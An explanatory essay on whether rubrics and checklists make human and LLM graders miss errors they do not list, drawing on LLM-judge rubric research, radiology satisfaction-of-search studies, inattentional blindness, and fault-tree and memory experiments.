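# Tunnel vision from explicit grading criteria: how errors outside the checklist go unnoticed

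## What it would mean for a checklist to narrow a grader's attention

People who grade essays, medical advice or computer code often work from a written list of criteria. Since about 2023, developers of language models have had other language models grade answers in bulk using similar lists. They use lists because graders without them overlook errors and disagree with one another. But a grader who is busy with the listed points may pay less attention to the rest of the answer, and may mark down a good answer because it took a form that the list's author did not expect.

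*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the first danger. A language model used the same criteria to grade an answer containing a safe instruction and a copy with a dose a hundred times too high, and its scores for the two were indistinguishable.

Another altered answer shows how this can happen. The question was about a child's ear infection. The original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for the pain, but the altered one suggested aspirin, which in children can bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. Suppose the checklist for this question had four criteria: the answer recommends pain relief, tells the parent when to see a doctor, explains when antibiotics help, and uses plain language. The aspirin version meets all four, so a grader who applies each criterion correctly will give full marks to an answer that could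 harm the child.

### Raters, rubrics and rewards

A rater, or grader, is a person or model that judges the quality of an answer. A criterion is one written requirement, and a checklist is a list of criteria that the rater answers yes or no. A rubric adds weights or score levels to produce a final score. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A holistic judgement is a single overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each requirement to one yes-or-no proposition. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's output, and it is called a verifier when it checks criteria one by one.

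In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. A judge model decides independently whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. A sentence in the answer can therefore change the score only by changing one of these verdicts, and a false sentence that changes none of them goes unpenalized.

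Developers also use such scores to train models. *RuACT* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A judge model marks each criterion "present" or "not present", and a program adds up the weighted verdicts to get a single number, the reward. Training then adjusts the learning model so that it is more likely to produce answers with a high reward. A false statement that doesn't affect any verdict therefore doesn't lower the reward.

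Criteria are still useful, mostly because unaided raters are not very good. *Content-Specific Checklists*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists trials of diagnostic checklists. One trial found an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without, but another, with primary care physicians, found no significant difference.

Studies in which annotators disagree are just as easy to find. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two groups of people mark the errors in the same machine-written summaries. Their marks overlapped by 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the texts and the counting method, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Some of this disagreement is real difference of opinion, but much of it may be oversight. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had annotators label phrases in model responses, and in many of their disagreements one annotator had missed a phrase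 and agreed about it afterwards. Agreement also depends on the kind of flaw. Three annotators in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) agreed well about how many incorrect facts each system produced (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but hardly at all about what was misleading.

### The two claims

The first claim is that raters miss unlisted flaws, meaning flaws that no criterion covers, more often when they have a list than when they have none. This is a stronger claim than that rubrics are incomplete. If raters caught unlisted flaws equally often with and without a list, the list would be incomplete but would not have narrowed their attention. Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in answers from three medical benchmarks, and the most common result was a tie between the original and the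 altered answer. That is strong evidence of incompleteness, but it doesn't show whether the same judge would have caught the errors without a rubric.

The second claim is that raters with a checklist mark down correct answers that take an unexpected form. A criterion may require a particular method, source or order of steps when the question required only the right result. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) labels this rubric fault "Misaligned or Rigid" and has a separate label for missing criteria.

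*Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, tests each proposed criterion for two problems. If a response could satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the central question, the method drops the criterion or gives it little weight. If a response could reach the correct answer by another valid route and fail the criterion, the method drops the criterion, downgrades it or rewords it to credit any valid route. Because both tests examine criteria one at a time, a list whose criteria all pass can still lack the one that would have caught the aspirin error.

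### Four ways for an unlisted flaw to escape

The rater may never look for errors outside the checklist, because the list also serves as an instruction about where to search. People do worse at finding targets they have only loosely in mind. Nartker (2020) reports that people looking for a mix of specific objects and broad categories miss about a third of the category targets. The wording of criteria can make this worse. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) distinguishes presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, from absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding something. A rater can settle a presence-based criterion by finding one sentence, but has to read the entire response to settle an absence-based one such as "contains no errors". If all the criteria are presence-based, as in the invented list for the ear infection, the rater can complete the form without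 considering whether the aspirin advice is false.

A rater may also stop looking for errors once the checklist is complete. Radiologists describe a similar effect, called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality in an image leads the reader to miss a second. With a checklist, finishing the list would prompt the rater to stop, rather than finding a first error. Raters who stop early should spend less time on the answer, which can be measured.

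A rater may also notice a flaw but have no place on the form to record it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) includes a judge prompt that gives the model one criterion and requires a reply of exactly one word, without explanation. Even if the model notices a problem with a dose three lines further down, it has no way to report it.

Finally, a full set of ticks may make the whole answer look sound. This can happen only if the grader also gives an overall verdict, either after the list or alongside it. It is a kind of halo effect, in which a grader who has given eleven good marks in a row is no longer suspicious. The grading instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) seem to reflect a similar concern, since they warn the judge against a near-perfect score "merely because no obvious error is found".

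When the form has no place to record an error, the fault is in the scoring, whereas the other three routes are faults of judgement. Even a rater who notices everything would give the aspirin answer full marks on the ear-infection list, because the score is the sum of four verdicts and all four are correct. Fixing that requires changing the form. With the other three routes, that rater would notice the aspirin, and a better form helps only if it also changes what ordinary raters look at and how they spend their time.

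An unnoticed flaw is one the rater did not see, while an unrecorded flaw is one the rater saw but had no place to score. The two look the same on the score sheet. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) suggests that the difference matters for models as well as people. It found that models given a narrow task left out safety-critical signals they would otherwise have reported, and it calls one such result, with GPT-4o, "looks-but-omits".

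Which of the four routes apply depends on how the grading is set up. Farrow and colleagues sent each criterion to the judge as a separate request. A judge that works this way can't stop at the end of the list or be influenced by a column of ticks, but it can still fail to look for an error outside the criteria, or have no place on the form to record one. All four routes can affect a person who fills in the whole checklist.

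### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment can test whether a checklist narrows graders' attention. Experimenters plant flaws in a set of answers, some covered by the list and some not, and randomly assign raters to grade with or without the list. They then measure how often each group finds the listed and unlisted flaws. Both groups grade answers with the same flaws, but raters without the list don't know that any of them were listed. Only the detection rates for unlisted flaws bear on narrowing. If raters with the list find fewer unlisted flaws than raters without it, the list has narrowed their attention.

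Raters given a checklist will almost certainly catch listed flaws more often than unlisted ones, but this doesn't show that the list narrowed their attention. The difference could come entirely from the list helping them find the listed flaws, or from the unlisted flaws being harder to find. To control for difficulty, the experimenter needs two versions of the list, so that each flaw is listed for some raters and not for others. Some answers should have no flaws, because otherwise a rater who objects to everything would appear to be perfect. If some of these flawless answers are also unconventional, the experiment can also test the second claim, by checking whether raters with the list give them lower marks than raters without it.

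After each answer, the experimenter asks raters in both groups an open-ended question, such as "Was anything else wrong?" If raters mention a flaw that their scores don't reflect, they noticed it but didn't record it. They probably didn't notice flaws that appear in neither place. The answer should be out of sight by then, because otherwise the question starts a second search and the experimenter learns what raters can find when prompted. This is difficult with LLM judges because the answer normally stays in the model's input, so a follow-up question leads to something more like a fresh reading than a recollection.

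*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, by Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, used parts of this design. The study randomised 90 medical students, who had to diagnose six simulated patients with breathlessness. Some students got a list of 17 possible diagnoses, in two versions, so that the list included the correct diagnosis for half of the cases. Accuracy was 75% when the list contained the answer, 43% when it did not, and 49% among students with no list. Compared with having no list, the 26-point gain is clear, but the 6-point loss is well within chance (P = 0.60). The study was only large enough to detect big effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss.

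The students with an unhelpful list also spent longer on each case than those with no list (4 minutes 20 seconds versus 2 minutes 59 seconds), which counts against the idea that they stopped early. But the test was favorable to lists, because Kämmer and colleagues told the students that the correct diagnosis might be missing and asked them to write down other candidates as well. Finding the one right diagnosis is also a different task from finding whatever is wrong with an answer.

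Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, addresses attention more directly. His experiment compared two computerised decision aids, and users of the more restrictive one identified fewer of the problems that the aid did not prompt. For LLM judges, *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) compared the same models with and without checklists and found mixed results. In one set of examples, a small Qwen model agreed less with human graders when it used the list, while a Gemma and a Mistral model agreed more. Overall agreement combines the four rates, so a gain on listed flaws can hide a loss on the others.

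### When a list costs more than it brings

Suppose that somebody ran the full experiment and got the following detection rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws | 60% | 80% |
| Unlisted flaws | 50% | 35% |

Attention has narrowed, by 15 points. Should the graders throw the list away? That depends on how many flaws are unlisted. Let u be the unlisted share of all flaws. The list adds 20 points on a share of 1 − u and takes away 15 points on a share of u, so the net change in overall detection is

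20(1 − u) − 15u = 20 − 35u percentage points.

The net gain is zero when u, the share of flaws that are unlisted, is 20/35, or about 57%. The list brings a net gain of 13 points if a fifth of the flaws are unlisted and a net loss of 8 if four fifths are. In general, the break-even share is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With Kämmer's figures, taken at face value, it would be 26/32, or 81%. So a list can be worth having even if it narrows attention, perhaps quite badly.

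Nobody knows u, and the person who wrote the list is badly placed to estimate it, because the unlisted flaws are the ones that did not come to mind. It will also differ a lot from rubric to rubric, since some have many more criteria than others. Farrow and colleagues count an average of 11.45 criteria per question in HealthBench and 2.16 in HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark of clinicians' queries. And u can change when the scores are used to train a model. Suppose 40% of the flaws are unlisted at the start, and training removes half of the listed flaws and none of the others. Of every 100 original flaws, 70 remain, 40 of them unlisted, so u has risen from 40% to 57%. In the invented example, the list would then no longer help on balance, although neither the list nor the raters have changed.

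So far, each flaw has counted equally, whether it is a misspelt name or a hundredfold overdose. If an unlisted flaw is on average k times as serious as a listed one, the net change becomes 20(1 − u) − 15ku, and the break-even share is 20/(20 + 15k). This share falls to 40% if k = 2 and 21% if k = 5, but rises to 73% if k = 0.5.

The medical evidence gives some reason to doubt that k is below 1, even though a sensible rubric writer would list the gravest dangers first. Farrow and colleagues had two clinicians review each error in a sample of the planted errors and judge whether it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed 69% of the time overall. For wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, they always agreed that it could, although there were only nine examples of each type. These two types were also among the errors that the rubric scores reflected least,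 probably because an answer can contain any number of doses and thresholds, and the rubric writer cannot foresee which of them will be wrong.

When a score is a sum, enough satisfied criteria can outweigh one disastrous statement, even if a criterion covers it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses a ceiling instead. If a core factual claim proves false, the corresponding score may not exceed 40, however good the rest of the answer is. This prevents the answer's strengths from offsetting the error, but only if the judge notices it.

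## Radiology from the 1960s: missed second findings, and the checklist as a cure

Radiologists have worried since the 1960s about abnormalities that an expert can see clearly but still leaves out of the report. Tuddenham, in a 1962 paper on how readers of X-rays make mistakes, and Smith, in a 1967 book on diagnostic error, suspected that a radiologist who finds one abnormality feels that it explains the image and stops looking before finding the next. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits Tuddenham with naming this "satisfaction of search". Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, cite an estimate that such misses make up as much as a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error.

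Tuddenham also suggested that radiologists could prevent missed findings by working through the film in a fixed order instead of letting their eyes wander. Researchers later turned that advice into checklists and tested them. Hardly anyone in radiology suspected that checklists might also cause missed findings.

### The same film with and without a nodule

Nobody tested Tuddenham's idea for almost thirty years. Testing it is difficult partly because a film with two abnormalities may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to the first find, such as a more cluttered chest. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum's group at the University of Iowa avoided this problem by taking chest films that showed a genuine abnormality and making a copy of each, identical except for a simulated pulmonary nodule, a small spot in the lung. Radiologists read both versions, and the group compared how well the radiologists detected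 the genuine abnormality in each. If they did worse on the copy, the nodule must have been the cause.

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of genuine abnormalities that the radiologist reports. It can fall because the radiologist sees less or because the radiologist has become more cautious about reporting. To separate the two, Berbaum's group asked for a confidence rating with each report. An experimenter can then count only the most confident reports as a "yes", or count the hesitant ones as well. Each cut-off gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of films without a genuine abnormality where the radiologist reported one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for one who guesses. This area equals the probability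 that the reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen abnormal film than to a randomly chosen normal one.

A radiologist who becomes more cautious has fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which moves the results down along the same curve and leaves the area under it unchanged. If the radiologist sees less, the whole curve drops and the area shrinks.

*The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016) reports that, counting even their least confident reports, radiologists had a hit rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 24% on films without the added nodule, and 57% and 18% on films with it. Both rates fell, so at least part of the drop in hits came from more cautious reporting. Comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate helps show whether the radiologists also saw less. At 10% false alarms, one method of calculation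 gave a hit rate of 49% without the nodule and 44% with it (P = 0.03), but three other methods gave gaps of 3 to 5 points that could easily be chance.

The Iowa group's early experiments, from 1990 and 2000, found a loss of accuracy that had disappeared by 2015. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski report that adding a nodule made no difference to accuracy (P = 0.93) but made radiologists reluctant to report anything else (P < 0.001). When they reanalysed the early studies, they found the same reluctance as well as the loss of accuracy. They suggest that changes in training and practice may explain why the loss disappeared.

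This matters for anyone applying the idea to grading. If a radiologist half-sees a shadow and decides not to mention it, the omission is closer to an unrecorded flaw than an unnoticed one, even though the form had room for it. Telling that radiologist to look harder may not help.

### Why the second abnormality escapes

The original explanation was that radiologists stopped searching too early, and for a long time the evidence seemed to contradict it. In 1991 Berbaum's group timed radiologists and found that they spent as long on films with two abnormalities as on films with one. A later study tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the genuine abnormality for as long with the nodule present as without it. Samuel and colleagues did find shorter inspections in 1995, but they allowed only 30 seconds per film, and Adamo and colleagues point out that the radiologists ran out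 of time on more than 80% of trials. Psychologists then studied the problem in the laboratory by asking volunteers to find letter Ts among Ls, and saw them keep searching after finding the first T. They adopted the name "subsequent search misses" because it doesn't assume that searchers are satisfied after the first find.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that most of the radiology studies were wrong to measure the total time on an image, because it includes the time a radiologist spends examining and reporting the first find, which can hide a shorter search for the second. A study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of slices, fits their argument. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the total hardly changed.

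Their own experiment used faint faces hidden in photographs of forests. Each scene had no face, one face or two, and some faces were much easier to spot than others. Sixty members of the public found a hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the scene also had an easy face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% of hard faces when they were alone and 50.0% when an easy face was present. After subtracting the time spent on reporting, Hollingworth and colleagues found that members of the public who missed a lone hard face had searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, compared with 12.8 seconds for those who had found an easy face and missed the hard one. People who usually searched longer after finding an easy face also had a smaller drop in accuracy on hard ones (r = −0.32).

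These results are good evidence that early stopping contributes, though the last is only a modest correlation. Stopping was also partly sensible, because 36 of the 60 scenes had an easy face and only 12 of those also had a hard one. In two thirds of the scenes with an easy face, there was nothing left to find.

Experimenters have also had to correct a bias in how they measure the effect. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so a count restricted to targets found second contains mostly hard ones. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show how to calculate the detection rate that one should expect if the first find did no harm. Let p be the detection rate for a hard face on its own, and let q be the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. The count leaves out the scenes in which people found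 the hard face first, so the expected rate is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

In the forest experiment, p was 0.583 and q was about 0.88, which gives an expected rate of roughly 55%. The observed rate was 46%, so the apparent loss shrinks from 12 points to 9.

Finding something may also change what a person is looking for. A radiologist who has just found a nodule would then be primed for more nodules and less ready to notice a broken rib. The best evidence comes from a simulated baggage check with nearly a hundred kinds of forbidden object. Adamo and colleagues report that people missed fewer second objects when these resembled the first, and fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. But people still missed some identical objects, so priming can't explain every miss. This explanation is the closest to the worry about checklists, since a list of criteria could also prime a grader for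 some kinds of flaw, although the priming in these experiments came from finding an object.

Finding a target also seems to use up attention and memory. People miss fewer second targets if the experimenter removes the first from the screen after they find it. They are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, or if it sits among clutter that wouldn't have hidden it had it been the only target. Adamo and colleagues regard this as strong support for the theory, but complain that it lacks a specific mechanism to explain why finding one target interferes so much with finding another.

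In the eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so failing to get as far as the second abnormality cannot explain most misses. In the letter searches, people had never looked at about half of the targets they missed, perhaps because a letter can be anywhere on the screen, whereas radiologists know where to expect abnormalities in a chest.

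### Three trials of the checklist

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues in the Iowa group, 20 observers said aloud what they were attending to as they read chest films. Unexpectedly, adding a nodule to the films did not make them miss more of the other abnormalities. The researchers guessed that each observer had made up an informal checklist in order to have something to say, so they tried a formal one.

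In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) had 20 new observers read 57 films, with and without the nodule. For each case, the observers filled in a page of a booklet, reporting on the lungs, the heart and vessels, the bones and so on. The nodule again had no detectable effect. But the observers' area under the ROC curve averaged 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the earlier group, who had talked while reading the same films (P < 0.001).

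The missing effect doesn't show that the checklist helped, because the 2016 paper reports that accuracy seemed to be lower even on films without the nodule. If a checklist makes people worse at this easier task, the gap between the tasks can close without anyone getting better. The researchers suspected that the booklet forced radiologists to take their eyes off the film and to search in an unfamiliar order. According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade-press account of the trial, 18 of the 20 radiologists found the booklet tedious.

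The comparison is weak, though. The two groups took part in different studies, and neither read films in the ordinary way. The gap of 0.07 could mean that the checklist did harm, that talking aloud helped, or both. Only a group that read the same films with no checklist and no commentary could show which.

The 2016 trial replaced the booklet with a spoken checklist, so that the twenty radiologists could keep their eyes on the image. They read 64 films, half of them with a genuine abnormality, with and without an added nodule. When the nodule was there, the average number of correct reports of other abnormalities fell from 21 to 17, and false reports fell from 17 to 13. Berbaum and Krupinski had seen the same reluctance to report in radiologists without a checklist. Since every radiologist in the trial used the checklist, the results can show that it failed to prevent the effect, but not whether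 they found more or less overall than they would have without it.

A checklist did help medical students find more abnormalities on chest films that had several. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) randomly assigned 40 students to read 18 chest films with or without a checklist, after all had heard a short lecture. On the 13 films with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of them and students without it found 41.9% (P = 0.04), a difference of about 3.2 abnormalities over the 13 films. On the three films with a single abnormality, students scored 27.5% with the checklist and 25.0% without it. That difference is well within chance, but three films are too few to conclude much.

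This is the only one of the three trials with a proper comparison group, and its results favour the list. Kok and colleagues suggest that students gain because they don't yet have an experienced radiologist's automatic mental checklist. But seven of the 20 students who used the list thought it was incomplete and could mislead a reader. The paper gives the example of an entry for rib fractures, which might lead someone to forget other rib diseases or fractures of other bones.

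The Iowa lists named regions of the body, and they left almost nothing out because nearly everything on a chest film lies in some region. The students' list also named regions, but it added pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses. A rubric for medical answers can likewise name broad categories or specific items. "Check every dose" covers a hundredfold overdose that the rubric's author never imagined, while "recommends pain relief" does not cover the aspirin.

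### Missing what nobody asked for

Satisfaction of search occurs after a radiologist finds a first abnormality. A checklist is an instruction, so it could narrow a grader's attention before the grader has found anything, and could cause a miss even when the missed flaw is the only one in the answer. Experiments on satisfaction of search add a second abnormality without changing the instructions, so they don't test for this narrowing. That would require giving people different instructions for the same image. Thirty years of experiments with added nodules therefore provide little evidence about whether a list of criteria makes people miss what is not on it.

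Incidental findings are a closer parallel to errors outside a checklist. They are abnormalities that matter but are not what the radiologist set out to look for. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* gives the example of a lung nodule. The same nodule is the main target when the doctor requesting the scan suspects cancer, and an incidental finding when the doctor suspects pneumonia.

In the most famous demonstration, in 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five lung CT scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of the 24 did not report the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

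Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but fully visible while concentrating on something else. The gorilla result alone doesn't show what effect the instruction had, because radiologists with no particular target might have missed the gorilla too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler laboratory experiment that provides a comparison. People tracked either black or white shapes on a screen while an unexpected grey object crossed it. Those tracking black shapes noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and those tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. The objects were the same and only the instruction differed, so the instruction must have affected what people noticed. Telling radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are bright, may likewise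 have made the dark gorilla harder to notice.

The gorilla result probably exaggerates what a checklist would do to a reasonably suspicious grader. Hults and colleagues insist that a true test of inattentional blindness needs an object that people have no reason to expect. If someone looking for a fracture has also been told to report anything else odd, that person is dividing attention between parts of the task rather than ignoring the other problems. Similarly, a person who grades medical answers knows that they can contain errors the criteria don't mention. The result may apply better to a grader who believes that the criteria are the whole job.

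Instructions also help radiologists find what they are told to look for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, a detection rate of 65%. Two radiologists who knew to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients, or roughly 93%. A grading criterion should help in the same way with the flaw it names.

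### A laboratory version of the incidental finding

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, looked for ways to reduce misses of this kind. Volunteers memorised three pictures of specific objects, such as one particular mug, and the names of three categories, such as animals. They then searched displays of up to 12 objects for anything that matched. The pictures represented the suspected diagnosis, and the categories represented incidental findings, which a radiologist has in mind only in a general way.

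Volunteers missed 30% of the category targets. Reminding them every ten trials, by drawing a red box around an object and asking whether it was a target, made no difference. They were right about the boxed category targets 98% of the time, so they knew what an animal was but didn't pick it out when they had to search. With only one picture and one category to look for, volunteers still missed 26%.

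Nartker and colleagues then split the question in two, asking first about the pictures and then about the categories. Volunteers missed 35% of the category targets. They took a little over two seconds to answer the first question and about one second to answer the second, which suggests they missed targets because they had done most of their searching before the category question, and that general question did not prompt a proper new search.

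A full checklist did help. All six targets appeared beside the display, and volunteers had to click "yes" or "no" for each one before moving on. Misses of category targets fell to about 18%, but each trial took about 8.5 seconds. Nartker and colleagues doubt that radiologists would put up with answering separately for every possible incidental finding, since the list for a lung or an abdomen would be very long.

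Some of the improvement may have come from category targets being more common. They appeared on about 18% of the checklist trials but only 10% of the trials in the first experiment, and people miss rare targets more often. In an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, which used no checklist, the miss rate for categories fell from 36.6% to 23% when category targets became as common as pictures.

The checklist experiment also showed that a second target increased misses for pictures but not for categories. Volunteers missed 1.3% of picture targets that appeared alone and 4.5% when there were two, which looks like satisfaction of search. They missed 18.5% of category targets that appeared alone and 18.1% of those that appeared with a picture target, so finding another target first doesn't explain why categories were hard to find.

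### Listed and unlisted abnormalities

None of these trials deliberately left items off a checklist to see what its users would miss, as experiments in auditing have done. Radiology trials that separate listed from unlisted abnormalities are hard to find. The Iowa lists covered almost the whole film. Nartker and colleagues put every target on their list. Kok and colleagues used a list that named particular abnormalities, but reported only total scores.

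In *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, Lavender and Greer (2024) had 32 radiologists read chest CT scans to test a four-item checklist meant to reduce inattentional blindness. Such a short list could omit a lot, so the design would suit a test of whether checklists narrow attention if the experimenters counted the findings the list covers separately from the rest.

Kok and colleagues assigned students to the two groups at random and scored each abnormality separately, so they could perhaps use their existing data to compare how often each group found abnormalities that the checklist doesn't name. There may not be many, because they compiled the list from textbooks and the advice of two senior radiologists, aiming to cover what students usually miss.

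## Fault trees and audit checklists since 1978: what happens to the items left off

The radiology trials used lists that covered nearly everything on the film. In an earlier psychology study, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) removed whole branches from a diagram of car trouble to see whether people would allow for what was missing.

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, with more specific causes under each. In the 1970s engineers used fault trees to estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident. Such an estimate leaves out any cause the tree's author forgot, so a common safeguard is a last branch labelled "all other problems".

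### A car that will not start

The full car tree had seven branches: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. People imagined 100 occasions when a car would not start and estimated how many each branch would account for. Other people did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that branch should have grown by the number assigned to the three missing branches in the full tree.

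People with the full tree put about 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and another 39 on the three branches that the shorter tree lacked. People with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but their average was 14. About 6 of the 39 cases from the missing branches were moved there, and people spread the other 33 over the branches they could still see.

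The figure of 47 comes from the first group's opinions, not garage records, but it doesn't have to be accurate for the comparison to be valid. Both groups were estimating the same thing, so a tree with fewer branches should not have changed the answer.

Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity in experienced garage mechanics, who must have known that cars have ignition systems. The mechanics did better than the students, but raised their estimates for "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still failed to adjust completely.

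"All other problems" in the car experiment is the same quantity as u, the unlisted share of all flaws, which determines whether a list is worth having. People who had a list in front of them estimated u much too low. A grader or developer who judges that a rubric covers nearly everything is probably making the same mistake. The rubric's author may do no better, since the mechanics knew about the missing causes and still allowed for only some of them.

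In the 1978 experiments, adding detail to the tree's branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made people think that part of the problem was more important. Rubric writers do a lot of splitting when they break requirements into yes-or-no propositions. If the result carries over to rubrics, a topic with five small criteria will seem more important than a topic with one, apart from any effect of the points attached to them.

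People given the shorter tree were estimating how often faults occur, so these results don't show that they would repair cars badly. A mechanic who underestimates the frequency of ignition faults may still find one when inspecting a car.

### Why the missing causes do not come back

People may underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree because they don't think of them. Psychologists use the term availability for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a fault tree brings to mind the causes it lists.

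Ambiguous categories could produce the same numbers even if people forget nothing. If the tree has no ignition branch, someone who remembers dead spark plugs might file them under "other engine problems", and the estimate for "all other problems" would still come out too low.

Another possible explanation for the low estimates, called credibility, is that people trust the tree. A reader who assumes that an expert drew it could reasonably, though wrongly, conclude that anything left out must be rare.

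Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether availability, ambiguity, and credibility explained the error. They recorded which causes people could generate, looked at how people sorted causes into branches, and varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree. Availability was a broad cause of the error. Ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designers could not remove it from the causes or the categories. Credibility explained none of the error, even though people had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree should contain.

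The result on credibility is discouraging for rubric writers. It suggests that trust in the list is not the main reason graders overlook unlisted flaws, so warning them that the list is incomplete probably won't solve most of the problem. A grader who believes the warning still has to think of what is missing while looking at the list. A warning may help more if it comes with a task, as when Kämmer's group asked students to write down other diagnoses, but their trial was too small to tell.

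### How a list can block memory

Seeing part of a list can make it harder to remember the rest, as the psychologist Norman Slamecka found in 1968. He had people learn lists of words, then gave some of them part of the list as a hint during recall. They remembered fewer of the remaining words than people who got no hint. Psychologists call this part-set cuing, and it also affects general knowledge. John Brown reported in the same year that people who had just studied the names of 25 American states recalled fewer of the other 25 than people who had not.

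The Search of Associative Memory model, which Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin published in the early 1980s, gives a way to work out how this could happen. In the model, a person starts with a cue, such as the question "what can go wrong with payments?" Every item in memory has some strength of association with that cue. The person draws one item at a time, and the chance of drawing item *i* is its share of the total strength:

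P(*i*) = S(*i*) / [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(*n*)].

After drawing an item, the person must still recover it well enough to name it, and this is also easier for strongly associated items. Drawing an item that has already come up counts as a failure, and the person gives up after enough failures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor knows eight relevant controls, each with a strength of 1, and a checklist names four of them. If reading the checklist raises the strength of those four to 3, their combined strength is 12 against 4 for the rest, so each draw has a 25% chance of producing an unlisted control. If the auditor gives up after three failures in a row, the chance of giving up before thinking of any unlisted control is 0.75³, or 42%. If the checklist had not strengthened the listed controls, each draw would have had a 50% chance of producing an unlisted one, and the chance of giving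 up that early would have been 0.5³, or 12.5%.

The auditor in this example remembers the four unlisted controls as well as before, and would think of them if asked about them directly. But when the auditor tries to think of other controls, the listed ones keep coming to mind instead, and each time they do, the auditor has a little more reason to think that there are no others.

Raaijmakers and Shiffrin put less weight on strengthening and more on the cues that people make for themselves. Someone without a list uses each remembered item to reach the next, and these cues lead to forgotten items more efficiently than cues from an experimenter. Other psychologists think that a list disrupts the order in which a person would naturally recall the material. They point to experiments in which people recalled the missing words once the experimenter took the cues away.

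On any of these accounts the harm depends on having to produce the unlisted items from memory. Auditors often have to do exactly that.

### Prompts for some of the controls

A company's internal controls are the procedures that guard against error and theft, such as requiring two people to approve each payment. An auditor evaluating them has to notice which are weak and which are missing. Audit firms give auditors computerised aids for this work, but no aid can cover every possible problem.

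Seow studied the harmful effects of that limitation by comparing two aids that differed in restrictiveness, the degree to which a program's built-in rules force people to adapt how they work. A program that shows one question at a time and requires an answer before showing the next would be more restrictive than one that shows the same questions on a page and lets people move between them.

In Seow's comparison, users of the more restrictive aid identified fewer of the problems it did not prompt. This suggests that the design of an aid affects how much its users overlook. The four-rate experiment instead tests whether a list is worse than no list.

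If a stricter design did worse on unprompted problems and no better on prompted ones, the looser design would be better however complete the prompts were. If the stricter design did do better on prompted problems, the choice would depend on how many problems the prompts left out.

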